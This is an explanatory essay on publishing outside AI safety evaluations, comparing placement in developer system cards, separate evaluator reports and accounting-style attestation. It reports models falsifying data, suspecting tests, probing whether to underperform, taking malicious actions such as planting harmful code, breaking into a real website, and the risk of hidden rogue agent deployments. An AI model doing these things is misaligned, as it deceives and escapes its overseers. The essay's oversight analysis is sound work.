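# Publishing independent AI safety evaluations: inside the developer's documents, separately, or as a formal opinion

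## Who writes what about a model's safety

Companies that build the most capable AI models write and publish documents about how dangerous those models might be and what protections they have put in place. They base these documents mostly on tests by their own staff. Non-profit groups, government institutes and specialist firms also test models, often before release, and sometimes read and criticise a company's safety argument. Usually the company has invited them and given them access, but occasionally they work on a released model without its developer's help.

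The developer may summarise outside evaluators' findings for the public, or the evaluators may publish their own report. Some people want a third arrangement, borrowed from accounting, in which an independent party signs a formal opinion on whether the developer's claims are accurate.

### The developer's documents

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on severe risks. The company names the abilities it would consider dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and commits to certain protections once a model crosses one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has analysed twelve published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Their common elements include capability thresholds, safeguards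 on deployment, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Company staff usually apply a framework in two stages. They test whether a model has crossed a threshold, and if it has, they test whether the safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough to go ahead.

A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. It covers biological weapons, hacking, honesty and the model's possible welfare, and it reports many scores on coding and science tests.

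A risk report argues that the danger from a company's models, taken together, is at a stated level. Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a separate schedule from its model releases. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case about misaligned models (models that pursue ends their developers did not intend) in eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without their overseers noticing.

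On 1 September, a few weeks after the risk report, Anthropic used the system card to revise the evidence for that first claim. Mythos 5.1 had scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on LinuxArena, one of the tests of covert ability. Anthropic still kept its overall rating at "low". Anyone checking the rating therefore needs both documents, though the public risk report is redacted.

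### What a safety claim looks like

Most safety claims are short, and a common kind places a model above or below a threshold. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats its three new models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and says that none reaches "High" in AI self-improvement. It also says its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Other claims rate the risk itself. In 2025 Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by two of its models as very low but not negligible, and METR examined that wording in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

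A one-line claim about a model's safety usually rests on both measurement and judgement. For example, Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research. Under the company's framework, a model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons probably related to automation.

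Anthropic's main evidence on replacement is its staff's daily use of Mythos 5.1, in which the model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic also uses CoBench, an internal test in which a model has to diagnose engineering problems that the company's staff once solved. Anthropic thinks a full replacement would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. On acceleration, Anthropic cites an index of benchmark scores and internal measures, many of which it has removed from the public risk report.

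An outsider could examine that claim in several ways. They could test the model on research problems, assess whether staff impressions are decent evidence, or request the redacted measures and see whether they support the text. These tasks require different access and skills, and success at one is little indication of success at the others.

### Kinds of outside work

OpenAI sorts outside work on its models into three types in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). One type is independent evaluation, in which the outside team brings its own tests. For GPT-5, these teams tested how long the model could work unaided, whether it would deceive its overseers, how well it could plan laboratory work, and how well it could attack computer systems.

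In a methodology review, outside assessors study the developer's tests and results without repeating them. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. The worry was that a malicious user might train the models further until they became dangerous. OpenAI had simulated this itself at a scale few organisations outside the big laboratories could match, so it showed the assessors its procedure and asked for recommendations. It adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others.

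The last type is expert probing, in which specialists try the model on problems from their own field and rate how useful it is. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, biologists worked through scenarios they had devised, using a version that OpenAI had trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. They scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

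Several organisations can test a model before a single release. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, METR, Frontier Design and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, classifies the same work by three purposes: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

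Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. Assessors may rerun the developer's tests, which the Forum calls replication. They may review the methods, for example to see whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only skill at puzzles. Or they may do a "holistic review", checking the argument from the evidence to the conclusion. If a developer claimed that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone develop biological weapons, a holistic reviewer would look for unstated assumptions and for places where the developer had treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

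Robustness means checking whether the developer's conclusion holds under a different method. The assessors design their own tests or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks, such as virologists to help build a virology test.

OpenAI's categories map onto these fairly well. Its independent evaluations serve robustness, its methodology reviews serve confirmation, and its expert probing is mostly supplementation. The fit is loose at the edges. Replication involves running tests, yet the Forum counts it as confirmation because the tests are the developer's. And a biologist who stops rating the model's usefulness and starts trying to get past its safeguards has moved over to robustness. (OpenAI draws a similar line between expert probing and "red teaming", its word for attacks on safeguards.)

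Each function an outsider can serve leaves something unchecked, so it helps to know which one they served. The Forum concedes that a review of methods cannot catch mistakes that arise only when somebody runs the test. A holistic reviewer reads documents about how the safeguards should work but may never see them under attack. Attackers find only what their skill and imagination allow. Supplementation is the furthest from a check, since the outside expert helps the developer produce its evidence. A respected name in a system card may therefore mean that someone tried hard to prove the developer wrong or that someone helped design the tests.

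### Test results, reviews, audits and attestations

A test result describes a model. For example, METR (2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a "50% time horizon" of about 11.3 hours, counting its attempts to cheat as failures. This means the model succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The estimate doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to release the model.

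A review is an expert judgement of somebody's argument. For example, Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. A reviewer who reaches such a verdict may still think the claim is true.

An audit is a systematic check of an organisation's records and conduct against a standard set in advance. Accountants audit a company's books to check whether it followed the accounting rules. An auditor of an AI developer might search its internal logs to check whether staff ran every test its safety framework requires, on the right model, before release.

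An attestation is an independent party's signed conclusion on whether someone else's claim meets stated criteria. For example, an accountant might sign a statement that a company calculated its published greenhouse-gas emissions according to a recognised standard. For AI, the claim might be the sentence about Mythos 5.1 and automated research, and the criteria would have to define "replacing" a researcher and specify how much evidence is enough. Audits and attestations overlap, because an audit of annual accounts ends in a signed opinion.

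The examples of tests and reviews here are real AI work, while those of audits and attestations come from accounting or are invented. The Frontier Model Forum leaves auditing out of its classification. METR has also been careful about the difference, writing in a footnote to its findings on Mythos 5.1 that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". It went further on GPT-5.6 Sol, saying it did not believe the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, but it warned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The UK institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, before its name changed in February 2025, that the science was "too nascent" for outsiders to certify that a system was safe.

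### Where the text appears, and who controls it

Debates about publication tend to conflate where an outsider's finding appears with who decides what the text says. Not everything in a system card is the developer's version, and not everything on an evaluator's website is independent.

*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of METR's model evaluations either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Most are labelled "Partnership". The evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen are labelled "No company involvement", and no developer had a say in their text. Together, the DeepSeek and Qwen evaluations, two system-card passages and the GPT-5.6 Sol report cover all four combinations of placement and control.

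| | Developer writes the text, or must approve it | Evaluator's own wording |
|---|---|---|
| **In the developer's document** | Expert red teaming of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes in its own words | METR's findings on Mythos 5.1's research ability, which Anthropic prints as a quotation |
| **Published separately** | The GPT-5.6 Sol report, which METR wrote and OpenAI had to approve | The June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR did without the companies |

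The table simplifies control, which comes in degrees. A company has more control over a passage it writes than over someone else's draft that it has a right to approve. According to METR, OpenAI checked the GPT-5.6 Sol report for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. In the opposite corner of the table, METR chose the wording about Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic published the document that contained it.

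Some cases fall in between. METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, reached its own conclusions and published the report itself. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) recounts.

There are three positions on where outside evaluators' findings should go. The first is that they belong in the developer's own document, beside the claims they bear on. The second is that evaluators should publish them separately, under their own names and on their own sites. The third is that an independent party should issue a formal opinion on the developer's claims, using standard language and published criteria.

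The first two options specify where outside results appear, but not who controls what is published. Someone who wants the results in the system card can still insist that the evaluator write the passage, and a separate report can still need the developer's permission. A formal opinion addresses both placement and control. In financial reporting, the auditor's opinion appears in the company's annual report, next to the accounts, and the company has no right to edit it.

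## The case for reporting outside results in the developer's own document

OpenAI made the main public case for this arrangement in November 2025, when it described its external testing programme. The company has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it summarises their findings in its system cards. It also supports evaluators who want to publish something longer, once it has checked their text for confidentiality and accuracy. So OpenAI holds that readers of a system card should find outside results there, but accepts that the results can appear elsewhere too.

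OpenAI gives several reasons for the programme. Staff who test their own company's model may confirm what they already believe, and outsiders guard against that and may notice risks the staff have missed. OpenAI also wants more organisations to become good at this work, so it offers every outside tester payment, in money or free use of its models, whatever they find. Some decline, and METR takes no payment. OpenAI also wants the public to see how outside findings affect its decisions.

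Only the wish to show the public how findings affect decisions is directly relevant to where the findings should appear. OpenAI says little about placement, so much of the case for publishing outside results in the developer's own document has to come from the company's later advice to evaluators and from what developers do in practice.

### How a summary gets into a system card

The process starts with a test window, in which the developer gives evaluators access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that may differ from the one it later releases. These windows are short. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 before its release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on their safety practices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests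 models for deception and sabotage, had three days with Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on only two of them.

The evaluators then send their results to the developer, and companies handle these results differently. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings. Anthropic tried to reproduce the findings and compared them with its own investigations. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind took the evaluators' raw data and analyses, had its own experts rate how severe the harms were, and wrote the reports itself. It didn't name the evaluators.

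OpenAI sometimes publishes an excerpt that it and the evaluator have agreed on. In other cases it writes its own summary and shows it to the evaluator before release. It told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it has the "final say" on what goes into a card.

The published paragraph may be the developer's paraphrase or the evaluator's own words, and readers can't always tell which. The Astra card describes Apollo's tests in the third person ("Apollo believes that...") and doesn't identify who drafted the passage.

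The difference can change what a reader concludes. Anthropic's summary at the front of its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk from automated AI research as low and adds one sentence on METR, whose testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5 has almost the same sentence. METR's own passage, later in the 5.1 card, includes the footnote about not verifying compliance, which the summary leaves out.

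Anthropic's sentence is accurate, but I expect many readers of the summary to assume that METR checked the rating. A finding can be consistent with a rating that nobody outside the company has checked.

### What a single document offers

A journalist, customer or official who opens a system card on release day finds the outside results without needing to know who ran the tests. The Astra card covers work by the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the security firms Gray Swan and Irregular. OpenAI also corrects the card in place and keeps a dated log of changes. Within three weeks of release, the company had said more about the limits of its alignment tests and revised health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

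Timing alone is a weak reason to publish outside results in the developer's card. OpenAI published its preview card for GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, and METR published its separate report the same day. A link in the card would have led readers to the report.

The argument from context is stronger. A score from an outside test means little unless the reader knows how the evaluator got it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples. When the UK institute let models use 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million in a hacking exercise, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting successes the model got by cheating.

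A system card can add the developer's thresholds and safeguards to that context. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. In the same chapter of the card, OpenAI reports that Astra fell short of the mark on all four tests for its "Critical" threshold in biology, so readers are less likely to assume from the high score that the model had crossed that threshold. They also learn that SecureBio ran its capability tests with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. However, OpenAI set the marks for those four tests itself, with advice from outside experts, and calls its approach preliminary.

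Outside results in the same document can also make the developer's own results less reassuring. OpenAI planted an off-limits target in some very hard hacking problems and found that Astra never attacked it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort setting. The UK institute ran a different simulation, in which the model seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outsiders, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute added that Astra often suspected a simulation, so its behaviour in real settings might differ. The card includes both tests, and anyone who read only OpenAI's would be too reassured.

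### Accuracy, secrecy and access

Developers also know things about their models that outside evaluators may not, so they can catch evaluators' mistakes. OpenAI usually cites the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant details. An evaluator who left that feature out would understate what the model can do. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, which should prevent some of these errors before anyone drafts a summary.

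Some details of safeguards and test results are dangerous to publish. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) advises developers to give assessors only the information they need, and warns that a detailed description of a safeguard could help someone defeat it. On a SecureBio test of evading screening, Astra produced the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both criteria. OpenAI reports the score and SecureBio's doubts about whether the plan in that answer would work in practice, but leaves out the plan.

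Printing a finding also puts the developer on record as having received it. Critics can hold OpenAI to the reasons it published for rejecting some of the outside advice on gpt-oss. The Astra card reports Apollo's finding that the model falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, along with frequent signs that Astra had detected that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI printed that conclusion, so it would now be awkward for the company to cite Apollo's low rates as proof of good behaviour.

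The last argument is that evaluators who cooperate with a developer can start before release and see more than the public does. OpenAI has given some evaluators early checkpoints, internal test results, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers).

Access to the model's reasoning changed what Apollo could learn about GPT-5.5. Apollo told the model that high scores might lead to restrictions on it, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. It still answered correctly, which by itself would have been reassuring. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected it was in an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples.

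Deeper access also carries risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had reached the real internet and acted outside intended limits during tests at both the UK institute and Irregular. At Irregular, a fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards. Developers may become more selective about which evaluators they give deeper access.

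### Which arguments require control of the wording

The arguments from timing and context require only that outside results appear in the developer's document. A passage in the evaluator's own words, printed next to the relevant threshold, would serve the reader at least as well as the developer's paraphrase. Letting the developer control the wording weakens the argument that publication puts it on record as having received the findings, because a developer that softens a finding is on record as having received only the softer version.

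For accuracy, the developer needs to see a draft and have a chance to object, but it doesn't need the final say. If the two sides still disagree, the evaluator can keep its wording and the developer can print a reply underneath.

Somebody has to be able to remove dangerous details or trade secrets from the text, but that is a much narrower power than writing the summary.

Outside evaluators can get access without having their results included or paraphrased in the developer's own document. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version with its guardrails removed, the raw chain of thought and information about internal incidents, and METR still published separately, subject to OpenAI's approval.

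Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, told the Future of Life Institute that it had committed in advance to reproduce an independent report in its model card without redactions. But it declined to name its evaluators, so readers would have trouble judging how independent they were.

The developer's paraphrase is shorter than a full evaluation, which helps because few people will read several full evaluations inside a system card that already runs to hundreds of pages. But the evaluator could also write the short version.

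### Selection and softening

The main objection to reporting outside results in the developer's document is that the company has a stake in how the results look. Without printing anything false, it can choose which findings to mention, how prominently, and what reassurance to put after them.

The Astra card is a mixed case. OpenAI printed the UK institute's worrying result in detail, along with Apollo's caveat, which is evidence against a policy of hiding bad news. But the card's opening, the part of a long document that most people read, lists seven points about the safety of the launch. One is that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and none mentions the UK institute's finding.

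Reporting outside results in the developer's own document also lets the developer respond last. The UK institute found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own testing campaigns had confirmed this, but the institute couldn't verify the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that the public had only OpenAI's word. Publishing the finding separately wouldn't have fixed that, because the institute needed to test the final version properly. Still, when a company's assurance appears directly below an outsider's finding, a hurried reader may attribute both to the outsider.

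Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic overstated how far outsiders could verify its claims and understated how serious some declines in safety were. This criticism concerns the card as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about how Anthropic treats outside findings.

Developers can reply that evaluators sometimes publish fuller accounts themselves. OpenAI points to longer reports by METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo on an earlier model, o1. An evaluator who has published at length can expose a misleading summary, which gives the company a reason to write a fair one.

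The reply works only where a longer report exists, and OpenAI's right to approve reports based on pre-release access limits what evaluators can put in one. If readers need the evaluator's report to judge whether the developer's summary is fair, the case for the system card depends on evaluators also publishing separately.

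## The case for evaluators publishing separately

A system card covers one company's model, comes out on a day the company picks, and deals mostly with the dangers in the company's own safety framework. An evaluator that publishes its own report can cover other dangers and several companies, pick the date, and decide what goes in the first paragraph. The UK institute could have opened its own report with the GPT-6 Astra result that OpenAI left out of its card's opening.

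The choice of threat model, an account of how a harm could come about, probably matters most because it largely determines which tests are worth running. If the worry is that a terrorist could use a chatbot to cause harm, the evaluator should attack the safeguards on the released product. If the worry is that AI agents inside the company might escape its control, the released product is nearly irrelevant. The evaluator needs to know what the company's internal models can do, how staff use them and who monitors them. An internal model can pose that risk months before it has a system card, and some internal models may never get one.

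Evaluators may also investigate incidents, and that work doesn't fit well in a card for a new model. In August 2026, for example, METR published a brief investigation of how AI agents had behaved and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The fullest example of separate publication is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR examined whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The report follows a plan from METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), where METR proposed to assess each company as a whole and then combine the results into public reports on the industry.

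Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits.

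One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. The report came out on 19 May 2026.

The companies could withhold facts, but they had no right to approve the public report. Once a company had cleared its facts, it couldn't block or soften METR's conclusions. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its evaluation reports for approval, and the new terms haven't replaced the old ones. Five weeks later, METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve.

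In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says the breadth of the work and the depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed: agents couldn't hide a sizeable rogue deployment from an active company investigation. METR also argues that, for risks from misaligned models, periodic assessments of whole companies look much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model when it goes public. Although METR was writing for its funders, this argument holds up because the risk comes from models the companies are already using.

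### What METR gave up

METR warns that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and it explains why.

Any company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started the process and dropped out. The option to withdraw is most attractive to a company with something to hide, which could leave if it disliked its private report.

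The report opens with a redaction statement, in which METR says that no company removed information important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But METR decided what counted as important. Some details that supported the report's main claims were redacted without any note, and METR says it had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. For example, it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That would be ordinary editing if METR applied the same standard to flattering claims, but it may have been more willing to keep those.

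METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so it mostly gave up one of the main attractions of publishing separately, the chance to compare developers.

METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing these compromises. Still, all of them favour the companies. The report is therefore better evidence for the problems it describes than for the absence of others, and missing facts could most easily undermine the reassuring half of METR's conclusion.

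### Government institutes

Government institutes also publish under their own names, and they have been more willing than METR to compare developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US standards agency NIST, published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI ran the model on its own servers.

For each topic, CAISI published a table with its verdict, its results and whatever the developer had reported. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 roughly between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, at coding. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7.

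CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for hacking ability, safeguards, or resistance to hijacking (attacks that plant instructions in the emails or documents a model reads), and then supplied its own results. For example, GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks in developing software exploits. Developers seldom list in their own documents the tests they didn't run, so such gaps are much easier to see in an outsider's report.

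In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. CAISI had already reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability. The two institutes have an agreement to share research and testing, so their findings aren't fully independent, but they still provide more confirmation than a reader could get from one developer's card.

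The institutes have also used their control over when they publish. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make the weights public by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a warning was more useful before the weights were public than after. The institutes reported that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, though the network had no active defenders.

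A government institute can publish reports like these without a developer's permission, but it may need its own government's. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented an executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The order called for a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities.

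Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. He argued in his letter that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI resumed publication in July.

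CAISI publishes an unrepresentative sample of its evaluations. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But since two joint tests with the UK in 2024, every evaluation of a named model on NIST's news list has been of a Chinese model. Those reports include American models mainly for comparison.

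Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none from CAISI. So a reader who wants to know what government testers found in American models may learn more from the developers' cards than from CAISI's website. This suggests that separate publication doesn't guarantee disclosure.

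The choice of topics can be political too. Khanna (2026), writing as the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI plan had told CAISI to study these problems and to publish as appropriate.

Politicians can also add their own emphasis. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates". None of this makes CAISI's scores wrong, but it belongs to a department that promotes American industry. In October 2026 the White House was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials into its own offices, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relates. (The institute has since changed its name to the Center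 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

### What a separate report should contain

A report that stands alone has to supply the context a system card would have given. Canada's AI Safety Institute offers advice on this in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED is the country's industry ministry). At a minimum, it wants evaluators to give:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is meant to represent
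- the method, including how they graded the answers
- the model version and its settings
- the limitations of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer

The institute illustrates uncertainty with a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. If the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions, the score could plausibly fall between 74% and 89%. Another model that scored 87% might therefore be no better, and a report that gave only the two scores would mislead readers.

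The institute wants evaluators to publish openly by default but hold back dangerous question sets, working methods for getting past safeguards, and some test questions that developers might otherwise use to train later models. It also suggests varying the amount of detail by audience. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments could see more, and the developer would be told about the vulnerabilities it needs to fix. Evaluators can therefore protect sensitive details themselves.

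The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes representing nine countries and the European Union, offers more technical advice. Its *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026, tells evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on or off, and why. It also tells them to report how much reasoning effort they allowed the model and which company's servers it ran on, since the same model can perform differently on different hosts.

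Evaluators should also adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another. Otherwise the prompts may be fitted to those particular questions, and the score may overstate the model's ability. If the model says it suspects a test, evaluators should report this beside the results and discuss how it affects them. The network adds that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

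The network's guidance covers tests that software can grade automatically, and mostly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, studies of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It therefore barely applies to reports like Apollo's on deception, or to how METR should get from its evidence to a judgement on the four companies.

The network's members agree that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They haven't agreed on how flexible a standard template should be.

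Canada's item on conflicts of interest could go further. Besides knowing that an evaluator worked with a developer, readers need to know whether the developer could remove parts of the report or block its publication. METR's account of its terms with the four companies is a decent model for that disclosure.

### Scattered, late and dependent

Separate reports are harder to find. Someone looking into one model might have to track down the system card, a page on METR's website, a UK blog post and a NIST document. The reports can also be long. The Frontier Risk Report runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR, though the main evidence on capabilities, alignment and safeguards takes up only about thirty. This is a real drawback, though links from the system card would reduce it.

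System cards also scatter information across separate documents. Comparing GLM-5.2 with its rivals from the developers' documents would mean combining scores from tests run under different conditions. CAISI instead put five models and nine benchmarks in one table.

Late publication is a bigger problem. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, and NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of it on 17 July. METR's assessment window closed on 16 March, nine weeks before its report appeared. In April, between those two dates, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK institute had ever seen. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, so its reassurance would soon be out of date.

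Evaluators can publish sooner if they accept less evidence. The Kimi K3 assessment came out a week after the model's release, but the institutes called it preliminary and based their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks. They updated the page in August.

How much the delay matters depends on the reader. A report that arrives next month is little help to a company deciding this week whether to adopt a new model. But someone who wants to know whether AI companies can keep control of their internal agents doesn't need the answer by a launch date, and will find a careful report more useful than a hasty one even if it comes two months later.

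CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 suggests a partial answer to OpenAI's worry that outsiders may run a model badly. CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommended and a prompt from Z.ai for mathematics problems. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. It then checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's own results on two benchmarks.

That check works only if the developer has published comparable scores and the evaluator can run the same version of the model. The evaluator has to ask the developer about any unpublished safeguards or internal monitoring it needs to know about.

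Dependence on the developer's goodwill is harder to fix. CAISI could publish what it liked about GLM-5.2 because it had downloaded the weights, but it couldn't have studied a company's internal agents that way. Evaluators who want to see more have to offer something in return, and they may have to give up a lot, as METR found in the autumn when Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence on the pace of research.

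Evaluators whose findings go into a system card also depend on the developer's goodwill for access, and may lose control of the wording. The Frontier Risk Report's terms at least limited the influence companies gained in exchange for access. METR could limit that influence further by announcing the participants at the start, so that people would notice if one left. But it let companies leave without an announcement in order to protect its relations with them, and some might have refused to join without that option.

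## How attestation and audit opinions work in other fields

METR had to negotiate with four companies over which facts it could publish and on what terms the companies could drop out. An accountant who signs an opinion on a company's claims has less to negotiate, because professional standards set who may do the work, what they must ask for, and what they must write if the company withholds something.

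*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the main international standard for accountants examining something other than past financial accounts, such as an emissions figure. In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the equivalent attestation standards, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates audits of listed companies. The three bodies use different terms, but the basic method is the same.

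### The three parties

Suppose a cement company states that it emitted 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide last year. Under the international standard, the company is the "responsible party", because it answers for the emissions. The "practitioner" is the independent accountant who checks the statement. The "intended users" are the people who will rely on it, perhaps lenders who want to know how a carbon tax would affect the company.

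The company may be one of the report's users, but it can't be the only one. It may also hire and pay the practitioner, and often does. The practitioner must follow an ethics code that covers shareholdings in the client, recent employment there, family ties, the size of the fee, and other services sold to the client. The code manages the conflict of interest that comes with being paid by the client but doesn't remove it.

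In an attestation, someone other than the practitioner has already measured the subject. If the accountants measured the cement company's emissions themselves, the IAASB would call the work a "direct engagement". The company couldn't turn it into an attestation afterwards by adopting the accountants' figure as its own. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon resembles a direct engagement because METR did the measuring. Its review of Anthropic's sabotage report is closer to an attestation because Anthropic had made the argument first. Neither was a formal engagement of either kind.

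### The assertion and the criteria

American practitioners normally want a written assertion. PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an older AICPA text that the board still keeps, defines an assertion as a declaration about whether the subject matter conforms to the chosen criteria. Without a written assertion, a practitioner may still be able to report, but should restrict who can use the report. In 2020 the AICPA added a direct examination, in which the practitioner measures the subject matter and the responsible party doesn't have to (AICPA, 2020).

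A written assertion makes it hard for the company to shift responsibility to the accountant later. The IAASB says that whoever measured the subject must have a reasonable basis for the result, and that a practitioner's report does not replace the company's own checks.

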